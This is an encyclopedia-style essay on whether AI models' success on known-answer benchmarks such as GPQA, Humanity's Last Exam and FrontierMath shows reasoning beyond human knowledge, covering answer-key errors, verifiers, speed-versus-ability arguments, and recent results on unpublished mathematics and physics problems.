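# Whether benchmark success shows that AI reasons beyond what humans can already answer

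## Benchmarks, answer keys and the argument against them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Many of the best-known benchmarks for large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) work like written exams. People normally write or agree on an answer key, which lists the answers that count as correct for each question, before testing any model. A benchmark is a known-answer test if someone already has the correct answer to every question.

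Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and commentators often take a high score as a sign that machines now reason as well as people, or better. Several researchers object that the tests cannot show that machines reason better than people, because people wrote the answers, and a model that gets every one right has produced nothing that people did not already know. The objection hardly mattered while models failed most exams, but it matters now because the best models get nearly everything right on some exams that specialists find hard.

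### How people build an exam for machines

David Rein and seven colleagues finished GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, at the end of 2023. Specialists wrote graduate-level science questions. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised, while skilled people from different fields got 34% with web access. "Google-proof" refers to this last score, since a good physicist with a search engine usually cannot answer the chemistry questions. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, called GPQA a high-effort benchmark for this reason in the organisation's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* and thought the expense worth it.

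Humanity's Last Exam, which first appeared in early 2025, is larger and covers over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the exam's 2,500 questions. Contributors submitted each question with a short answer and a written solution, and before review, software tested it on several leading models. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts at this stage, and about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. Contributors of the best questions shared a $500,000 prize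 pool.

The rules excluded open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and the answer must be a number. A separate language model scores each response by comparing it with the answer key and marking whether they match.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that early scores were low partly because they had rejected any question the models of the day could answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o initially scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8.0%, while later models have scored many times higher.

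Exams of this kind eventually saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. GPQA reached that point about two years after it appeared. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions, the "Diamond" subset, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash one point behind. The 65% for human specialists comes from the full set, so it is not directly comparable with these scores. Vals AI, another testing company, has stopped running the exam on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

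A high score can also result from contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The model may then be repeating what it has seen. One safeguard is to use questions written and published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its makers added nothing to its training data. Humanity's Last Exam also keeps a set of questions private, so that a much higher score on the public ones would be a sign of contamination.

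### The argument

The objection to known-answer tests has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Every question in a known-answer test has an answer that some person already knows.
2. The score counts how often a system's answers agree with those answers.
3. Therefore even a perfect score shows only that the system can give answers people already had. It may give them faster or more cheaply, or do alone what would otherwise take many specialists.

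Nobody alive could answer all of Humanity's Last Exam, and the GPQA specialists missed about a third of the questions in their own fields. A system that outscores every individual is useful and in one sense superhuman, which is consistent with the argument. But the argument is about whether a system can exceed what people collectively know, and on a test with known answers it can at most match that knowledge.

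Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, put the case most plainly in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025). He was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of scientific discovery into five or ten years. Wolf wrote that he had been a straight-A student who could see where an examiner was heading, but then found he was a mediocre researcher. He argued that benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, test whether models can answer "a set of questions we already know the answer to".

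Wolf's essay also contains a second objection, which is easily confused with the one about answer keys. He argues that breakthroughs come from asking questions that nobody has thought of, or dared to ask. He therefore gives little weight to "move 37", the move by the program AlphaGo that startled Go players in 2016, because the rules of Go had already defined the question. He expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians before long, but said he would not count that as a paradigm shift either. A few months later, he told Fortune (2025) that inventing Go is a bigger challenge than mastering it. A test made of unsolved problems would address the objection about answer keys but not this one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) leaves room for both, since its final test of mathematical discovery can be met by either solving an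 open problem or discovering a fruitful new concept.

People who build benchmarks from open problems, which have no published correct answer, give the narrower argument as their reason. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* that applying known techniques to problems with known answers has "a natural ceiling—human knowledge". Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenProblemBench* that for the leading scientific exams "the expected result is available when the task and its evaluation are constructed". *OEIS Open* (2026) says it uses open problems mainly because they show whether AI can advance a research field, and also because a solution cannot leak into training data before someone has found it. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collects unanswered questions from question-and-answer websites,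 makes the milder complaint that exam questions are unrealistic because nobody needs the answers.

All of these researchers were introducing a rival kind of test, so they had a motive to find fault with the old kind. But "Humanity's Last Exam" accepts much the same limit, saying that a high score on its exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is sometimes cited in the same breath, though her objection is a different one. In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, replied that a benchmark may carry the name of a broad skill, such as reading comprehension, without testing that skill in general, so a machine that beats people on the benchmark has not necessarily beaten them at the skill. She gave four reasons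 why a score may mislead:

- The model may have seen the questions.
- It may rely on patterns from similar questions instead of more general reasoning.
- It may exploit an accidental clue. One system for spotting skin cancer in photographs had learned to look for a ruler, which doctors tended to place beside malignant growths.
- Its score may not predict performance outside the test in the way a person's score does.

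Mitchell worries that the model is less capable than its scores suggest. The argument about answer keys applies even if the scores are accurate, so a benchmark could avoid all four of her problems and still have a ceiling. She has remained worried as scores have risen. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

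Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney go further than either Wolf or Mitchell. In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), they say that when AI takes an exam designed for people, the result measures only its performance on that exam. They argue that inferring more is like concluding that a calculator understands mathematics because it is quick. This claim, about whether test results carry over to anything else, is the one that defenders of benchmarks are best placed to attack.

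### The case for taking the scores seriously

The defence is that the model does not see the answer key, which is used only for marking. If neither the question nor its answer was in the training data, and a web search does not turn the answer up, then the model must have worked it out (or guessed it) from other things it had learned. That process did not depend on anyone else knowing the answer, so it should succeed about as often on unanswered questions of the same kind and difficulty. Surveyors likewise test a new instrument on distances that others have already measured before trusting it on new ones. On this view, tests with known answers are informative about unanswered questions because they let people check whether the model is getting things right.

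Burnham takes roughly this position. He says that a model that does well on GPQA Diamond without outright cheating will also do well on similar questions. His colleague Tom Adamczewski points out that a model cannot answer a Google-proof question by finding the solution written down, so it has to combine pieces of knowledge and do some reasoning. Parts of Humanity's Last Exam fit the defence even better. Its organisers accepted questions from contributors' unpublished research and hands-on laboratory experience. For such a question, the "some person" of the first premise may be one scientist who has told almost nobody the answer, so a model that answers correctly has probably not copied it.

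Defenders can also point to what models have done outside exams. Wolf wrote in 2025 that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. By the following summer, models had settled longstanding questions in mathematics. Wang and colleagues list, among other results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a proof from an internal OpenAI model that non-sofic groups exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. They refute the view that systems which excel at exams can do nothing else. They do not refute the argument about answer keys, however, because the proofs, not the earlier exam scores, established the ability.

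The two sides disagree about how broadly to interpret "questions of the same kind". Adamczewski acknowledges that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored around 50%. Open problems also differ systematically from exam questions. Exam questions have already been solved, and Humanity's Last Exam required every question to be solvable. Many open problems remain open because able people tried and failed to solve them, and some may have no solution of the form requested. Short-answer exams also test little of two abilities that Li and colleagues say open problems require: deciding which direction is productive and recognising when a plausible derivation still has a gap.

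### Four senses of "beyond"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "beyond what humans can answer", which can mean any of four things.

- *Not yet answered*: no one has recorded an answer, perhaps because no one tried. If someone picks two forty-digit numbers at random, their product is almost certainly a number that nobody has ever written down.
- *Tried without success*: capable people made serious attempts and failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved problems separate from the original FrontierMath, asked at its launch for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular pattern of symmetries, the group that mathematicians call M23. They believed that such a polynomial exists and had looked for it in vain.
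- *Out of practical reach*: people would not find the answer with any effort they could afford. The trillionth digit of pi is out of reach for people who work by hand, although they know perfectly well how to calculate it.
- *Beyond human checking*: people cannot follow or confirm the answer without relying on machines. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any flat map, with a computer working through far more cases than a reader could verify with a pencil.

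Ordinary programs can handle the multiplication, the digits of pi and the map proof by following methods people devised. An answer can therefore be beyond people in one of these senses even if no machine reasoned its way to something new, so it helps to ask who supplied the method.

A question may sit unanswered on a website for years because everyone who tried it failed or because no one cared enough to try, and it can be hard to tell which. For its open problems, Epoch AI asked the contributing mathematicians to estimate how many people had made serious attempts, and the estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100.

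If the argument about answer keys is right, a perfect score on a test with known answers does not directly demonstrate ability beyond humans in any of the four senses. Some person found each answer with a feasible amount of work, and anyone can confirm a response by comparing it with the key. But the argument gives no reason to deny that the same system has such abilities. As a prediction, the defenders' inference is most secure for questions not yet answered, which may differ from exam questions only in that nobody has got round to answering them. It is less secure for problems that people have tried and failed to solve, because their failure suggests that these problems are unlike the ones in the exam. An exam provides almost no evidence about a system's ability to find answers that people cannot confirm without a machine, because people cannot put such answers in a key on their own authority.

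## What a test with a human answer key can and cannot show

### Mistakes in the key

A score that counts how often a system agrees with an answer key also rewards agreement with the key's mistakes. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 80 of them. A model that answers every question correctly agrees with the key on the other 920, so it scores 92%. Another model correctly answers 900 of the 920 sound questions and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 50 of the faulty ones. It scores 95%, although it is right on 930 questions at most. Anyone who sees only the scores will assume that the second model is better and that the perfect model got 80 questions wrong.

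Errors on this scale occur in real exams. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that uses one million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

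In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside specialists and used several models as a cross-check. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which does not affect the score, so these counts do not show that the key was wrong on three-quarters of the exam. But models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average after the revisions. On the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, two leading models swapped places, much as in the example above. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% against 19.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro before the changes, and 52.5% against 48.9% afterwards, though Gemini stayed ahead on the exam as a whole.

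These figures warrant caution. The team works at Alibaba, which makes competing models, and it used models' answers to help find the faults, which may have tilted the revisions towards answers that models tend to give. Some of the repairs are also debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly below 100%, because the hardware does the arithmetic a little differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer might prefer the original.

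Mistakes also spread because benchmark makers often build on earlier benchmarks and copy the errors along with the questions, as Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of results. A detector based on it flagged suspicious questions, and 81% of these had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. The same analysis can identify models that agree with wrong answers unusually often. Poor wording can also affect how models rank. When *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models with and without the badly written multiple-choice questions, some moved by up to two places in the ranking.

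When a model disagrees with the answer key, the model may be right, but someone has to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the key, and found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school statistics exam. Contributors to the mathematics exam in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sometimes changed their own answers after reading the models' replies. Models have also corrected human solutions to much harder problems. In such cases, an exam produces evidence that a model correctly answered a question that its examiner got wrong, but the score counts the model's answer as a mistake.

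### One system against many specialists

The answer key to a broad exam pools the knowledge of many people. If 100 specialists each write ten questions for a 1,000-question exam, and each can answer her own ten and 50 others, each would score 6%, but together they would score 100%. A system that answers six out of ten questions correctly in every subject would score 60%, ten times any specialist's score, yet it would know less about each subject than the specialist who wrote the questions. A system can therefore score far above every individual and still know much less than people know jointly.

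The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways in which an intellect might greatly exceed a human one: by speed, by quality, or collectively. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes a collective superintelligence as a group of smaller intellects working together, which is especially good at tasks that people can split into parts and do in parallel. An exam is an ideal task of this kind because no answer depends on any other. A system with the knowledge of a hundred specialists can therefore score well without ever combining what they know.

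Combining existing knowledge could matter a great deal. One participant in the same discussion argued that the scientific community cannot absorb, or even be aware of, most of the information it produces. If that is right, no person can fully use what people collectively know, and a system with access to all of it might find connections between fields that nobody was in a position to notice. An exam made of separate short questions is a poor test of whether a system can find such connections.

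### Answers that the question writer planted

The argument also assumes that if somebody knows an answer, people were able to work it out. This assumption is safe for most exams, including Humanity's Last Exam, because the question writers worked out their answers. But a writer can also start with an answer and build the question from it. Similarly, someone who buries a coin in a field knows where it is, but would be no better than anyone else at finding a coin that a stranger buried there.

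Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. A test writer uses a laptop to pick two primes of 600 digits each, which takes seconds, then multiplies them and asks for the factors of the product. She knows the answer because she chose the primes, but no published method would let anyone recover them from the product in a reasonable time on existing computers. If a system gave the right answer, and nobody had leaked it, the system would have done something out of practical reach for people, even though the test had a human answer key.

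This is a counterexample to the argument in its general form, because the system would have shown an ability that people lacked even though they already had the answer. The exception is narrow, however, because it requires a question that is easy to construct and hard to undo, such as a cipher or a pattern hidden in random data. It does not extend to problems such as curing a disease, where nobody can plant the answer in advance. A correct answer also would not show whether the system had discovered a better method of factoring or had simply used enormous computing power.

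### Finding an answer and checking it

The factoring question does not need its key, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the two proposed factors. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, began a public contest with numbers of this kind in 1991 and said it had kept no record of the factors. Some of the larger numbers remained unfactored for more than twenty years.

Checking a number's factors is easier than finding them, even when the number is small. To factor 11,413 by hand, one can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first prime that divides it exactly is the 26th, 101, and the result is 113. Checking this answer takes a single multiplication, 101 × 113. As numbers get longer, the work of finding their factors by any published method for ordinary computers grows much faster than the work of checking them.

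When answers are easy to check, a program called a verifier can mark them. It tests whether a proposed answer meets the conditions of the problem, so it doesn't need to contain the correct answer. This means it can mark problems that nobody has solved, and human knowledge no longer limits the score. Using a verifier also avoids errors in an answer key, although its programmers may have made mistakes in the conditions.

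Many questions have no such check, and some have only a partial one. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Adding up the distances can confirm that a proposed route is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest possible. No known method can confirm that quickly for every list. Similarly, a program can test a proposed formula, but a claim that no suitable formula exists needs a proof. Either an expert must check the proof, or someone must write it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. For a question about the causes of a war, or about which experiment to do next, judging an answer may take as much knowledge as giving one.

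### Speed tests and power tests

People who make this argument concede that a machine may give known answers faster, but imply that this is a lesser achievement. Psychologists who design tests for people also separate speed from ability, though real tests often measure both. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* explains that a power test gives people enough time to complete every task, and the score depends on how many answers are correct. A speed test has fairly easy questions but too many for most people to finish, and the score depends on how many they complete.

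The psychologist Louis Thurstone defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which that person would have an even chance of success "in infinite time". Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, suggest a more practical version. As people slow down, their performance improves and then levels off, so a power test should measure them at the point where more time would make no noticeable difference. Few tests achieve this, because almost any time limit forces somebody to hurry. The limit can even change who scores highest, since working fast lowers some people's scores more than others'.

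According to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people's scores on timed and untimed versions of the same reasoning test agree fairly well, though the timed version also measures how fast they work. This agreement may not hold when people are compared with machines, because the difference in speed can be far greater than between two people.

It is also unclear whether AI models stop improving when given more time to think. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists as an open question whether a model could accomplish any task if it thought for long enough. In experiments, the gains tend to be logarithmic at best, so each doubling of thinking time adds about the same amount. If going from one hour to two raises a score by two points, going from 100 hours to 200 adds about two more. Epoch AI adds that capabilities too expensive today may soon become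 affordable, because models are getting cheaper to run. A score from a test run on a limited budget may therefore understate what the same model could do.

*Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* describes an early theory that divided intelligence into difficulty, extent and speed. Under this theory, if two people can answer the same questions, the faster one is more intelligent. A critic of benchmarks can accept that machines surpass people in speed, and in extent if that means the range of subjects they cover. The dispute is about difficulty, and an ordinary exam provides little evidence about that because a person has already solved even its hardest question.

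### Whether a faster mind is a better one

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, distinguished "weak superintelligence", a human-like mind running at a much higher speed, from "strong superintelligence", a mind that is also qualitatively better. He wrote that speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human one, and that some people think there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed. He added that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

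An email that Bostrom had sent to a discussion list the year before, *Genius dogs* (1997), suggests why. In it, he observed that any person of normal intelligence, given enough scrap paper, time and patience, could act as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. Such a person could carry out any computer program, including that of a superintelligence if intelligence is a matter of computation. Bostrom then imagined replacing the person with twenty poodles. Trainers would teach them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, and engineers would copy their brains into a gigantic computer and run them at great speed. The majority's response would count at each step, in case some of the dogs got bored. With the right instructions, the dogs would together perform feats of genius.

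Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that speed increases only the number of problems a mind can solve in a given time, not its ability to find good solutions. An uploaded dog, he wrote, "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". The two views are compatible, because the genius in Bostrom's kennel comes from the program, which the poodles run without understanding what they are computing.

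The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be better than ours in kind. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* (2022), he says that a brain with enough time and memory can run any program, so all hardware limits "boil down to speed and memory capacity", and people can extend both with machines. He also thinks that people can understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch's reply, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack speed or memory, computers will supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, he argues, then parts of the world have no explanation we could ever reach, and he considers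 that claim an appeal to the supernatural.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, found this hard to reconcile with the differences between people. He said that more than a fifth of American adults cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could really have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, unless they have brain damage, they lack the right knowledge and culture. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel thought a simpler explanation was that some people have less cognitive ability, and mentioned that identical twins who grow up apart have similar IQ scores.

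Commenters on the forum post object to the comparison with pencil and paper. One objection is that a limit on memory also limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. Another is that carrying out a calculation is not the same as understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, a person could compute an astronomically large number step by step and have nothing to say about the result. One commenter adds that a kindergarten child could learn each of the symbol manipulations behind some advanced physics and still have no idea why anyone would perform them.

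Deutsch can answer most of this by allowing his thinkers more time, more education or extra hardware in their heads, because his claim is about what is possible in principle. For the same reason, his claim is a weak guide to what actual people can do. He himself says there are many travelling salesman problems we could not solve in the age of the universe.

Deutsch also does not think that a machine could prove its intelligence by passing tests. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing. His standard therefore includes solving a problem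 whose solution is in no answer key, and choosing that problem, which Wolf considers the heart of discovery.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

How much extra speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. The table shows what a system could do in the same time if it ran a thousand times faster.

| How the work grows | Example | Effect of a thousandfold speed-up |
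|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the size | Reading a stack of papers | A stack 1,000 times as large |
| As the square of the size | Comparing every paper with every other | A stack about 32 times as large |
| Doubling at each level | Searching through a chain of yes-or-no choices | About 10 more levels |

The second figure is the square root of 1,000, about 32. The third follows because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024, so a search that could cover chains of 60 choices now covers chains of 70. Another thousandfold speed-up would extend it only to 80.

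If each step offers 30 options instead of two, roughly as in chess, the same thousandfold speed-up adds only two steps, since 30 × 30 is 900. Better judgement helps far more here. Suppose a player who searches ten moves deep learns to dismiss 27 of the 30 options at a glance, without ever discarding the one that matters. With the same work, that player can now search about 31 moves deep, compared with 12 from the speed-up.

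Speed can still let a system do things that people could not. A project that would take one person a thousand years of uninterrupted work is impractical if people can't divide it up, but a system working a thousand times faster would finish it in a year. Speed helps less when the work includes waiting for physical processes. Epoch AI names physical testing as a possible bottleneck for AI-driven innovation. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project less than ten times faster.

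### Which parts of the argument hold

A score on a test with a human answer key counts how many of the system's answers agree with the key. If the exam's writers worked out the answers themselves, some person already knows each one, except where the key is wrong, and there the system loses a mark for answering correctly. A high score on such an exam therefore doesn't show that the system can reason beyond what humans can already answer.

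This conclusion does not apply to every test with a key. A planted question can show that a system succeeds where people have failed, provided that capable people have attempted it without seeing the key. It can also show an ability that people cannot match in practice. Neither result would require a kind of reasoning that people lack, because on some problems greater speed would be enough.

A planted question cannot show that a system finds answers nobody has recorded, because its writer recorded the answer in advance. An ordinary exam can show this only by accident, when someone rechecks an answer marked wrong and finds that the system was right. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, a test can use a verifier instead of an answer key, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

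A planted question, whose author chose the answer in advance, is no more useful than an ordinary exam for testing whether a system can produce answers that humans can't check. If a system recovers two 600-digit primes from their product, the person who chose the primes can check the answer just by comparing the numbers, even if nobody can follow how the system found them.

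## Results on exams whose answers are known

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 could use tools, but the earlier models could not. The organisers' screening of questions also lowered the early scores. Most of the questions and answers are public, so later models may have been trained on some of them. Mistakes in the answer key also make the scores less certain.

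FrontierMath is better protected against leaks. It has 350 problems in four tiers of difficulty, and a program can mark the answers because each is a number or a formula. The problems are private apart from 12 published examples, according to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). However, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI paid for the project and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for testing, along with their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself.

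On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in 2025, or 13%. The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 was about 41% in December 2025. Digital Applied (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the lower tiers, where GPT-5.5 Pro matched it. OpenAI then announced a Tier 4 score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives a FrontierMath score of 94% by September. That figure probably covers Tiers 1 to 3 or all four tiers together, because Astra had already scored higher on Tier 4.

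Part of this rise came from repairs to the exam. In May and June 2026 Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, revised 135 and removed 12. Scores then rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same, which suggests that models had been losing points for correct answers. The 41% score from December 2025 predates the repairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the later scores.

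OpenAI's access to the answers explains only part of the rise. Memorising all 28 solutions would give a model only 58% on Tier 4. If the 98% covers the whole tier, Astra missed about one problem and must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch AI had withheld.

### A hundred questions from 49 mathematicians

Between 1 April and 15 May 2026, 49 mathematicians compiled 100 questions, most of them during a three-day workshop in Leipzig. Each question had one definite answer, such as a number or a polynomial, which the contributor worked out and the organisers withheld from the models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* reports the results in four stages.

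| Stage (2026) | Models | Tries per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May) | Five leading models and their predecessors | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 (May) | Three of the leading models | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 (June) | Two models that think for longer | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 (September) | Seven newer models, two of them in two modes | 1 | 91 | 1 |

A model's score depends heavily on how many tries it gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the ordinary single-try score. In the second stage, GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 tries, but only 52% of its attempts were correct, and it solved just 27 questions every time. Of the four questions that no model solved in September, weaker models had solved two in May with 20 tries each.

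Access to tools also affects scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions when it could search the web but not run code, and 90 when it could do both and think for longer. The first stage allowed neither tool, so the rise from 44 to 91 overstates how much the models themselves improved.

The difficulty of the questions is debatable. The contributors were research mathematicians, and a question qualified only if at most three of five leading models got it right. But that threshold is lenient, and at least one of the five models solved 59 of the questions at the first stage. The rules also barred any question whose solution relied on unpublished work, although many contributors would have preferred to ask about their current research. Some questions had so few possible answers that a model could have guessed correctly. The organisers describe the style as "exercises based on publicly accessible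 research". Such exercises can be very difficult for outsiders but routine for the person who wrote them. The organisers conclude that questions of this kind have reached their limits for testing the best models.

The September scores may also be less reliable because the questions had been public since June, though without their answers, and journals were starting to publish the papers behind them. The organisers expect future models to do better for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and they think such reasons may already have affected the fourth stage.

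### Proofs that only their authors had seen

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses problems that researchers have solved in their own work but have not yet made public. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten such questions with encrypted answers, and released the answers about a week later. AI systems collectively solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some of the solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems its staff had picked the best of a few attempts.

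The organisers tightened the rules for the next round. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. About 30 specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

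Contributors estimated in advance how hard their problems were, but these estimates poorly predicted what the systems could do. One problem, about an equation for a randomly disturbed quantity that spreads like heat, had taken three specialists four to five weeks. One system solved it by a different method, which impressed the referees. Larry Guth's geometry problem had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

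Another problem shows how much the systems can rely on existing work. Richard Schwartz had recently settled a conjecture, open for almost 50 years, about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. For First Proof he changed the question so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and some of the solutions used his terminology and labels without citing him. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do this fairly quickly, and had written that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

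Scientific American's article on that round was headlined *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. AI systems did better in the third round, in October 2026, although the problems could have proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, up from seven in June, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, compared with five for OpenAI's June entry. Every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil is a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts and a budget, and it draws on several models, including Astra, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

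The other systems did much worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that *MerLean*, another scaffold using OpenAI models, solved four problems, and that Anthropic's entry solved three and declined to answer five. A system built on Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved none. This round deducted marks for wrong proofs, so a system could score higher by giving no answer than by giving a bad one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed.

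First Proof removes the simplest alternative explanation of a high score, that the systems looked up or guessed the answers. They could not have found the authors' proofs online, and a correct proof is much harder to guess than a number. On the heat-equation problem, the system also found an argument the authors had not used. But a person had already proved the result in every case.

### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

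For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply in their areas of theoretical physics. Each problem had to relate to current research, and its answer had to be easy to verify but hard to guess and impossible to look up. The 50 problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Some came from private research notes, but more often a contributor took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it enough to produce a new answer.

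One problem concerns a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. It asks for the Page time, roughly when the entanglement between the black hole and its radiation stops growing. A published paper had worked this out in five dimensions, and the problem asks for it in four. The solver has to:

1. find the paper and work out what the terse question means;
2. adapt the equations to four dimensions;
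3. solve them numerically, taking care near the endpoints, where the equations break down;
4. extract the Page time from the solutions.

One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI, the few other people with the right background would have needed several days. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

The team tested five models as agents that could run code and work through a problem in many steps without human hints. Each model tried every problem once with web search and once without.

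| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search | Cost of all 50 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

In a single run, Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem attempted. If the problems were a random sample of such calculations, that score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. Web search made little difference, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. But they could not have memorised the final answers, because nobody had published them.

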